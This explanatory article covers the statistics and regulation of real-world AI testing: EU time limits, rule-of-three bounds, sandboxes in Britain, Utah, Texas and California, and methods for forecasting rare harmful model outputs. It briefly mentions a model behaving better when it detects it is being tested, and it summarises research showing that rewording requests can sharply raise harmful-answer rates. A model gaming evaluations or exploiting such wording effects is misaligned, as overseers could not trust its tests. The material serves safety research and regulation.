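Car makers face the same time limit but cannot use that option yet, because their live tests are still not allowed in AI sandboxes. A manufacturer that wants to observe the same prototype through two winters may have to rely on whatever testing national vehicle law allows.

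### Reasons for and against a short limit

Recital 141, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists the time limit among several measures to minimise risk and let authorities supervise. The obvious risk of a longer test is that it exposes more people to a faulty system. If a hiring tool marks down career gaps and nobody notices, a test that runs twice as long at the same pace will harm about twice as many applicants.

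A time limit also stops a provider from calling a market release a test. Article 60 does not cap the number of subjects or forbid the provider from charging its partners. Without a limit, the firm could supply the tool to every branch of the supermarket chain for three years, charge a monthly fee and keep postponing its conformity assessment. The definition of real-world testing requires the test to be temporary, but an authority would find that requirement much harder to enforce than a fixed end date.

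The main objection to the six-month limit is that the provider may afterwards release the system to far more people, whose consent Article 61 does not require. If a longer test would have found a serious fault, ending it at six months protected a few thousand volunteers but left everyone who came after them exposed to that fault.

A six-month test can also miss seasonal conditions. A test from March to August includes no Christmas recruitment, and a hospital that tests its triage program over the same months will see little influenza. Some outcomes take longer than six months to appear. By August the firm will know whom the employers rejected, but not whether the people they hired were good at the job.

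The limit is hardest on small firms. A large provider can find 50,000 subjects in six months, while a small one with three customers may need a year to find 2,000.

A provider can ease part of this problem by continuing follow-up after use of the system ends. After switching the tool off on 31 August, the firm could keep asking the employers how the new recruits are doing. This follow-up probably does not count as testing the system. The firm should describe it in the consent form.

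### What a test without failures shows

The time limit matters more for some harms than for others. Suppose the Amsterdam firm worries that its tool will occasionally attach one applicant's ranking to another's file. If recruiters see rankings for 1,000 applicants and the firm finds no such mix-up, it still can't conclude that mix-ups never happen.

If the true chance of a mix-up is p for each application, and the applications are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in n applications is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The firm wants to know how large p could be before a clean result became surprising. Statisticians usually draw that line at 5 per cent:

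(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, the *rule of three*, means that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For the firm, the upper limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of showing no mix-ups. Lower rates remain plausible, and some would still matter a great deal. An employer group that used the tool on a million applications a year could have up to 3,000 mix-ups annually, and that would still be consistent with the test result.

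For a product that people use continuously, counting time makes more sense than counting applications. One *person-year* is one person using the system for a year, or two people using it for six months each. If a company tests its depression chatbot on 2,000 patients who all start on the first day and stay for six months, the test covers 1,000 person-years.

Suppose that once in every 10,000 person-years the chatbot persuades a patient to stop a medicine, and the patient ends up in hospital. The company should expect 0.1 such cases in its test. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. Extending the test to the maximum of twelve months doubles the expected number and raises the chance to 18 per cent, so the test would probably still miss the problem. If ten million people then used the chatbot, it would put about 1,000 of them in hospital each year.

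| Patients | Length of test | Person-years | Chance of at least one case | Upper bound if there are none, per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 months | 1,000 | 9.5% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 12 months | 2,000 | 18% | 15 |
| 20,000 | 6 months | 10,000 | 63% | 3 |
| 20,000 | 12 months | 20,000 | 86% | 1.5 |
| 60,000 | 6 months | 30,000 | 95% | 1 |

The last column gives the highest harm rate that a test could not rule out if it found no harm. After the smallest test, the company could rule out only rates above 30 per 10,000 person-years. At that rate, ten million users would have 30,000 hospital admissions a year.

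These figures overstate what most tests can reveal, because few tests enrol everybody on the first day. If patients join at a steady pace over the six months, they take part for three months on average. The total falls to 500 person-years, and the chance of seeing a case falls to 4.9 per cent.

Enrolling more patients can make up for the short time. Since Article 60 sets no maximum number of participants, the company could in theory enrol 60,000 and have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case within six months. But it would have to obtain 60,000 informed consents for a system that has not passed its checks, and an authority might reasonably question whether something on that scale is still a test.

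### When the harm is already common

One case is enough to show that the system causes a harm only if that harm would hardly ever happen without it. Some people with depression go to hospital whether or not they use a chatbot, so a single admission during the test proves little. The company has to compare patients who use the chatbot with similar patients who don't.

Suppose 1.0 per cent of patients without the chatbot go to hospital during the test period, and the chatbot raises this to 1.2 per cent. With ten million users, that is 20,000 extra admissions over the same length of time. In a test with 1,000 patients in each group, the company should expect 10 admissions without the chatbot and 12 with it, a difference that chance alone often produces.

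A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × p(1 − p)/d² patients, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. This assumes the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect (*significance*) and 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if there is one (*power*). Here p is 0.011 and d is 0.002, so the company needs about 43,500 patients in each group. A more exact formula gives 42,700, which is also impractical.

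| Rate without the system | Rate with the system | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,500 |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 7,900 |
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 2,400 |
| 1.0% | 3.0% | 780 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. With 1,000 people in each group, the smallest rise the company could reliably detect would be from 1.0 to about 2.7 per cent.

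The same formula gives the size of the age effect that the hiring test can detect. If the tool raises the rejection rate for applicants over 55 from 70 to 75 per cent, the firm needs about 1,280 of them in each half of its random split to detect the change reliably. If a fifth of its 2,000 applicants are over 55, it has 200 in each half. With that number, the firm would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect only if the rate rose to about 82 per cent. The test could catch severe discrimination against older applicants, but it would probably miss moderate discrimination that is still unlawful.

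Before a test begins, an authority could ask the provider to calculate the smallest harm the test could detect and state it in the testing plan. The Commission could require this when it specifies what testing plans must contain. The calculation takes almost no effort, and it would make it harder for a provider to describe an uninformative test as proof of safety.

### Harms that start late

If a harm begins only after nine months of use, a six-month test cannot detect it, however many subjects take part. A million patients who each use the chatbot for six months provide half a million person-years of data, but none from after the ninth month.

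The extension helps less than it seems to. If all 2,000 patients start on the first day and stay for twelve months, the test covers three months of late use for each patient, or 500 person-years in total. If they join steadily over the first six months, only half reach the ninth month, and late use totals 125 person-years.

For harms of this kind, a small, long test is better than a large, short one. A sandbox authority that waived the time limit could let 200 patients use the chatbot for two years. This would give 250 person-years of use after the ninth month, twice as many as the test with 2,000 patients, and total exposure would fall from 1,500 person-years to 400. If no harm appeared, the rule of three means the test still could not rule out a late harm affecting up to about one patient in 80 each year. But it would give the company some evidence about late use, which a six-month test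 does not provide.

A limit in months therefore suits some risks much better than others. Doubling the length of the 2,000-patient test raises the chance of catching the rare harm only from 9.5 to 18 per cent, so a short limit makes little difference there. It matters far more where people's behaviour changes slowly, because the test may end before the change appears. One of the Amsterdam firm's questions is whether recruiters will stop reading low-ranked applications. They may read them carefully all spring and stop only in the autumn, when the test is over.

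### Why real tests reveal less than the figures suggest

All these calculations assume that observations are independent, which is seldom true. Suppose 20 recruiters handle the 1,000 ranked applications, 50 each. Some recruiters will miss many more errors than others, so the firm learns less from 50 applications handled by one recruiter than from 50 handled by different recruiters.

Statisticians correct for similarity within clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 50 observations per cluster, even a low ρ of 0.05 gives a divisor of 3.45. The 1,000 applications provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.3 to roughly 1 per cent.

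Software creates a stronger kind of dependence, because every subject uses the same program. If the tool misreads one two-column CV, it will probably misread nearly all of them. A test will find this fault quickly if it includes many such CVs, but will never find it if all three employers in the test make applicants fill in a standard form. The rule of three applies only to circumstances like those in the test, so finding no faults at three Dutch employers is weak evidence of how the tool will perform at a Polish hospital.

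The figures also depend on somebody recognising each harm when it happens. If the company recognises only half of the hospital admissions its chatbot causes, its chance of seeing a case in 1,000 person-years falls from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, and the upper bound after a clean test doubles. If it recognises one in ten, the chance is about 1 per cent.

Harm may well go unrecognized during a test. An applicant whom the tool ranks unfairly gets the same rejection letter as other rejected applicants. A patient who gets worse may stop opening the app, and the company will record a withdrawal. The company can't require people to say why they left, but it can offer a short optional questionnaire and report how many people left and when.

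### Updates during the test

An AI system may also change during the test. Suppose the chatbot company installs a new version after three months. Only 500 of its 1,000 person-years of data then concern the version it plans to sell. If it updates the chatbot every month, about 167 person-years concern the last version, and the chance that those data include a case of the one-in-10,000 harm is under 2 per cent.

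Combining data from all the versions is reasonable if the update could not have affected the harm in question, for instance if it only changed the colour of a button. This is hard to show for a language model, because retraining it to be friendlier, for example, could also make it more willing to agree with a patient who wants to stop a medicine.

The simplest answer is to freeze the system for the whole test, but this conflicts with the provider's duty to protect subjects. When the Amsterdam firm discovers the maternity-leave fault, it can't leave the tool unchanged until August to keep the statistics clean. It could limit updates to safety repairs, record which version produced each ranking and report each version's results separately. It could also run archived applications through the old and new versions. If the rankings differ on only three applications in 10,000, the earlier data are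 probably still informative.

The firm may not be able to freeze a tool that relies on another company's general-purpose model, because the supplier may alter or withdraw that model during the test. The firm should ask for a fixed version in its contract and check that this version will remain available until the end of the test, including any extension. A system that keeps learning from its users has no fixed version, so its provider should at least save regular copies.

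Article 60 does not specify how large a change requires a new approval. The authority approved a particular plan, so a change that makes the plan inaccurate, such as letting the tool send its own emails, presumably needs one. Sandbox participants can ask about a change, because Recital 139, in the text from the compliance company Prighter, extends sandbox supervision to *substantial modification*, a change that may require a new conformity assessment. A firm outside a sandbox has to judge for itself whether a change needs approval.

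### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Researchers have tried to estimate rare failures before they happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem in the table above, that a model can behave well in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, Jones and colleagues estimate each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. In an ordinary test, the model answers each question once and either passes or fails. A model that passes once may still fail the same question one time in 500, and an estimate of that rate is far more informative than a single pass.

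The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every question in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = a × score + b, where S is the share of questions that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n questions.

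The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics used to estimate things like the height of a once-in-a-century flood. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the one that gives a straight line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written questions for each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts for the worst question were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of those probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage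 points.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a company to release something dangerous. The method underestimated the worst question's risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions rather than only the worst ones. The experiments also showed that the overall risk can be high even when no single question is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

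Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little computation but ignores every other way of saying the same thing. Sampling whole answers is more realistic but takes much more computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that computation with *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

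With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy. They also showed that a single try can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had answered 74 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once.

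Their most worrying result is that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the same Llama model from about one in eight million to 28 per cent. A company that tests one wording per topic could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of more than a million. Estimates from 30 per cent of the rephrased requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70 per cent well, but that larger group was only about twice the size and consisted of rewordings of the same requests.

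These methods could complement a real-world test. If each of the 2,000 patients sends the chatbot one message a day for six months, the company will have about 365,000 real messages. It can replay the most worrying ones hundreds of times offline without exposing anyone to the answers. The company needs a legal basis for reusing the messages and must leave out any that patients have asked it to delete.

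However, the forecasts would not reach very far into a large release. Jones and colleagues tested theirs over at most three orders of magnitude, which means going from 365,000 messages to 365 million. Ten million users sending one message a day would pass that number in just over five weeks. Forecasts beyond that range would assume that the trend stays linear, which nobody has checked.

The method also assumes that later users will ask the same kinds of questions as the test subjects, but volunteers who know they are in a trial may never ask what a desperate user would. Both methods, as tested, measure single answers, so they could miss harm that builds up over months of conversation in which every reply looks acceptable.

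Importance sampling has practical limits too. It relies on an automated judge to decide which answers are harmful, and such judges make mistakes. Angell and colleagues tried it only on small open models. It also requires access to the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a company that builds its chatbot on somebody else's closed model would have to ask the supplier to run the estimate.

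## How other countries supervise trials of unreleased AI

The EU controls a live test mainly by limiting its length and requiring the subjects' consent, while other governments use different controls. Britain's medicines regulator keeps the systems it tests away from patient care. The US state of Utah lets patients use an AI system while doctors check its early decisions. California allows driverless cars onto its roads in stages and can withdraw their access.

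Programs also differ in what they offer companies. In an *advisory sandbox*, a regulator helps a company apply the existing rules, all of which still bind it. In a *waiving sandbox*, the regulator agrees not to enforce certain rules against the company for a limited time. EU sandboxes are mostly advisory, although they also protect participants from fines. California's permits fit neither category, because the state waives no rules but decides what each company may do.

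| | AI Airlock (UK) | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Texas sandbox | California's driverless-car permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | Advice | A waiver of named licensing and telehealth rules | A waiver of state rules that the agency approves | Permission for one stage at a time |
| Who may enter | Developers of medical AI whom the regulator selects | Companies that negotiate terms with the state | Companies with an approved application | Manufacturers that meet insurance and safety conditions |
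| Consent or disclosure | The tests do not affect anyone's care | Patients get notice, consent and may ask for a doctor | The application must assess effects on consumers and privacy | Passengers in pilots get notice; nobody asks other road users |
| Duration | About five months of testing | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more | Up to 36 months, which the agency may extend | No overall limit |
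| Oversight and stopping | The regulator advises and an expert board supervises the programme | Monthly reports and review by doctors; either side may end it at any time | Quarterly reports; the agency may remove a participant | Crash reports; the state may restrict or suspend a permit |

### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the AI Airlock in April 2024 to find out where the law on medical devices fits AI badly. The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) counts 51 applications, about three-quarters of them from micro and small firms. The agency chose seven systems, grouped so that several products would face the same legal problem:

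- Tortus, which listens to medical consultations and writes the notes
- Nu & Aegis, a conversational and monitoring system for weight loss from the company Numan
- Safe Summarisation, a National Health Service (NHS) tool that drafts discharge summaries
- Eye2Gene, which detects genetic eye disease
- DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by cancer risk
- PANProfiler Colorectal and Octopath, which both examine tissue slides for cancer

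All seven went through workshops in which regulators, doctors, patient representatives and engineers discussed invented scenarios. Tortus, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler were also tested, first on controlled data and then in what the MHRA calls a real-world environment. The MHRA uses this term for tests on retrospective or synthetic data, separate from any decision about a patient's care, so most of this would probably count as laboratory testing under the AI Act. The MHRA helped choose the questions to be tested, but the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, so the results were not independently checked by the regulator.

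Even so, the results from Tortus are a good argument for testing beyond the laboratory. The company's note-taker had two safeguards. One, which removes invented content from the notes, worked equally well in controlled tests and in production. The other, which resists attempts to manipulate the model through its instructions, performed well in controlled tests but made no significant difference in production, because real users were not trying to manipulate the model. A developer who relied on the controlled tests would have overestimated how much that safeguard contributed.

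Tortus also measured how often its notes went beyond the product's stated purpose, which is to document a consultation without influencing the diagnosis. About 39 per cent of real-world notes showed signs of this without active safeguards, compared with 20 per cent with them. A device's intended purpose determines how strictly it is regulated. If one note in five goes beyond that purpose, the regulator has approved a product that behaves differently from its description.

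Workshop participants considered Numan's system a wellness service when it gave general diet advice, but not when it combined blood-test results, a long-term memory of the user and personal explanations. Each of these features seemed low-risk by itself. A company that adds such features gradually could therefore end up with an unapproved medical device without intending to.

Octopath exposed a weakness in how regulators measure accuracy. It found 32 per cent more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did. Molecular staining suggested that many of the extra cells really were dividing, but a regulator who compared the system only with human readings would count them all as mistakes.

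The Airlock's most practical work was on updates. A *predetermined change control plan* is an agreement, made before approval, on which changes a company may make later and what evidence it needs for each. The plan for Safe Summarisation covers new prompts and new underlying models. It blocks changes that fail set thresholds, which use the same measures as routine monitoring, such as the rate of invented content. A provider testing under Article 60 of the AI Act could usefully include similar terms in its testing plan.

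Such a plan has to cover more than the software. DeepX asked whether doctors could gradually stop confirming its results, which would make the product much riskier even though the model hadn't changed. An update to PANProfiler improved its performance without changing its purpose or risk class, but current guidance is unclear about whether such an update counts as a significant change.

The MHRA concluded that Britain needed legal provisions on change control plans and more guidance on how to apply them. A draft law published in 2026 contains such provisions for products that need outside approval. The Airlock was probably only partly responsible, because regulators in several countries were already working on the idea. An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants valued the Airlock's open discussion but most often asked for it to produce clearer, system-wide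 guidance. The Airlock's technical experts thought that testing should last 6 to 12 months. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026.

### The proposed AI Growth Lab

Britain may add a sandbox called the AI Growth Lab, which would cover the whole economy. The government has described it as a supervised, time-limited space to modify or disapply certain regulatory requirements (repeated in Penketh, 2026, *BCS’ response to the AI Growth Lab consultation*). *AI Growth Lab*, a call for evidence from the technology department (DSIT), proposes that the Lab operate throughout the UK in the areas of regulation that Westminster controls.

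The Lab remains a proposal. The call for evidence closed on 7 January 2026. On 5 June the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the responses would inform further policy development, and he still spoke of what the Lab "would" do. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces his answer.

The Royal Statistical Society supports the idea but argues in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* that the biggest barriers to using AI are missing skills, poorly prepared data and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. If so, waiving rules will help fewer companies than the government hopes. The Airlock offers some support for this view, since its participants mostly wanted someone to explain the rules. But an advisory sandbox attracts companies that expect advice to help, and a company that the law prevents from operating has little reason to join.

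### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can agree to adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two early participants: ElizaChat, a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

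The agreement that has attracted the most attention is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Most American states, including Utah, let only licensed professionals do this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, allows the software itself to authorise renewals. The state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised. It also frees the company from the usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

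Doctronic may use the waiver only for an agreed list of about 190 medicines, which contains no controlled substances, and may not use it for its other services. All other laws still apply, including those on privacy and cybersecurity, and injured patients keep their legal remedies.

To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

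Before any of this, the company must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state, and the patient must acknowledge the notice. The company's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, adds that patients will consent to take part and can ask for a doctor at any point. These protections are more than many online services offer but less than Article 61 of the AI Act requires. For example, patients would not necessarily learn the aims of the experiment or be able to have their data deleted if they withdrew.

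The agreement reduces supervision as the number of patients grows:

1. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. They review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. They then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The company has described a stricter version, in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine (Fortune, 2026). The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicine. If these are the categories, doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, rather than only those of 250 patients.

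By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only error rates above 1.2 per cent. After 2,250 such renewals, the limit would fall to about 0.13 per cent, but that figure combines medicines with very different risks. In the third phase, if the AI makes one serious error in 1,000 renewals and doctors review a random tenth, they have a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. A better sample would include more of the risky medicines, such as blood thinners, and fewer of the vitamins also on the list.

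### What Utah has found so far

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Where the AI and its supervising doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team that tried to break the system found possible weaknesses. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit were due in later phases.

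In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and sent the other 28 per cent to a doctor, according to TechTarget. The reviewing doctors mostly agreed with its recommendations, but they were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cites the small sample as another limitation.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (Azra Bihorac, 2026) summarises the newest figures, which are less favourable and come from records that journalists obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company claims 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Of the renewals reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns and had two doctors disagree with the AI. That is a little over 2 per cent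 if the reviewers checked all of the nearly 600 renewals, and more if they checked only a sample.

Agreement with doctors is also a poor measure of safety. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that such agreement does not by itself show that the tool is safe to work independently. One reason is that a doctor who reviews the AI's interview sees mostly what the AI saw. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, both will approve the renewal, and the case will be counted as a success.

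Access to health records would reduce this problem. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to use safely. Bihorac cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that found no public sign that the system can see laboratory results. According to the article, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of health records against how little information doctors often have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it is less helpful for deciding how safe the AI could be, since a computer can read a long medical record much faster than a busy doctor.

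Utah's pilot also raised the question of who should be involved in overseeing a trial. The head of the state's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that its members learned of the programme from the news. The five people overseeing it were AI specialists, and none was a doctor, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members objected in a letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot but could change or cancel it (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

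Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is a stronger power than any in Article 60. That power is useful only if the state can tell when to use it. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold at which the pilot would stop. Choosing a threshold impartially is hard once a popular project is running.

Utah has started to fix the evidence problem while expanding the programme. The state recruited ten volunteer clinicians and began an independent review of the Doctronic results. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that in October 2026 the state approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Stevens (2026), in *Utah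 launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that outside evaluators will take part. It would have been more sensible to finish reviewing the first pilot before approving the others.

### What each kind of sandbox can teach

The MHRA learned from the Airlock where its rules are unclear. It could not learn whether any of the seven products would help or harm patients, because the tests did not use the products in patients' care. Participants in an advisory sandbox must also follow every rule, so the regulator never sees what would happen without a particular rule and learns little about whether that rule is necessary.

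A waiving sandbox can in principle answer that question. To find out whether a prescription renewal needs a doctor, Utah has to compare the health of patients whose medicines the AI renewed with that of similar patients whose doctors renewed them. The Doctronic agreement requires the company to report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but does not include a comparison group. The state could add one by assigning willing patients at random to the AI or to a doctor, and then count hospital visits in each group. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the comparison would detect only large differences, so the pilot would have to grow first.

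Utah's approach has a reasonable defence. Many people in rural areas struggle to see a doctor, and a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets can come to harm too. An advisory sandbox would not help that patient, because the law would still require a clinician. This is a good reason to allow the experiment and to measure missed doses and delays, since reducing them is the benefit that would justify the risk.

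### Texas and the proposed federal sandbox

Texas has a broader waiver scheme. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets the state's Department of Information Resources approve tests of up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause. Applicants must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they would deal with any harm. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish the company for breaking a waived rule. The state cannot waive the Act's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

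Texas gives companies a standard procedure, while Utah negotiates each agreement separately. A standard procedure is easier to repeat and fairer to firms without political contacts. But Utah's approach produces a public document that specifies each safeguard, including how many prescription renewals a doctor must check. Texas could improve its scheme by publishing equally detailed terms for each participant, since outsiders can't easily judge a company's quarterly report without knowing what the company promised.

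US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. The agencies responsible for those regulations would review the applications. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for a total of ten.

Cruz argues that many federal rules predate AI and block useful products for no good reason, and that the United States could lose its lead over China as a result. Applicants would have to explain the risks and how they would reduce them, and they would still have to follow every law the government had not waived. Congress would also learn which regulations companies most want to escape, and could repeal the obsolete ones for everyone.

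The last point is the most persuasive, but it doesn't require ten-year waivers. Two years would be enough to learn whether most rules are obsolete. After ten, the company would have customers and investors who depend on the exemption, and restoring the rule could destroy an established business. Competitors without a waiver would also bear costs that the company avoided. Renewal should therefore depend on evidence from the previous two years, and the agency that knows the risks should have the final say, because a medical device regulator is better placed to judge an unfinished heart monitor than a White House science adviser.

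### Driverless cars: permission by stages

California regulates driverless cars by *staged release*, which means opening a system to larger and larger groups of users, with a check before each step. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. A permit sets out where and in what conditions the cars may drive, so a company can start on quiet streets in good weather and apply to expand later.

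Such a scheme can measure experience in miles as well as months. In April 2025 the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Mileage is a better measure than the AI Act's six months, because a company with 200 cars learns much more in the same time than a company with two.

California can restrict or suspend a company's driverless operations after granting it permits. In August 2023 the state asked Cruise, then owned by General Motors, to halve its driverless fleet in San Francisco after a collision with a fire engine. That October, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

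In the most recent example, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

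The state could respond in this limited way because it controls where the cars drive. If it could only have left Waymo alone or shut it down, it might have hesitated to act over an incident without injuries. A European authority has a similar option during a test. After release, it can still restrict a system, but the AI Act gives it no series of permits to use.

Waymo has far more safety data than a six-month test could produce. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough that a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result still depends on which human drivers Waymo chose for the comparison.

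Deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the reasoning behind the rule of three to American roads, where drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has only now driven about that far, after years on public roads and several generations of hardware and software.

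The freeway incidents show another limit to counting miles. The 82 per cent is an average over all of Waymo's driving, presumably most of it on city streets, so it is little guide to how the cars perform on closed freeways. The incidents would not have changed the figure either, because no one was injured. To catch such faults, a regulator needs reports of near misses and a count of miles for each kind of road, including difficult places where a car has hardly driven.

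## Behaviour that appears only in wide use

Waymo's freeway faults appeared after years of testing and gradual expansion. A small supervised test can miss a fault for four reasons. The fault may be too rare to occur among the subjects, or the subjects may never use the system in a way that triggers it. It may occur only when many copies of the system act at once. Or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Enlarging the test helps most with rare faults and much less with the others.

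### Rare cases

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the shares of ChatGPT's users who show signs of serious mental distress in a given week. The table lists these shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into numbers of people, using the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The last two columns apply the same shares to a test with 2,000 people.

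| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week among 800 million | Expected per week among 2,000 | Chance of a week with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 3 | 5% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 3 | 5% |

These figures count signs of distress, and nobody knows how much of that distress ChatGPT caused. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis, so the safety question is how the chatbot responds to them.

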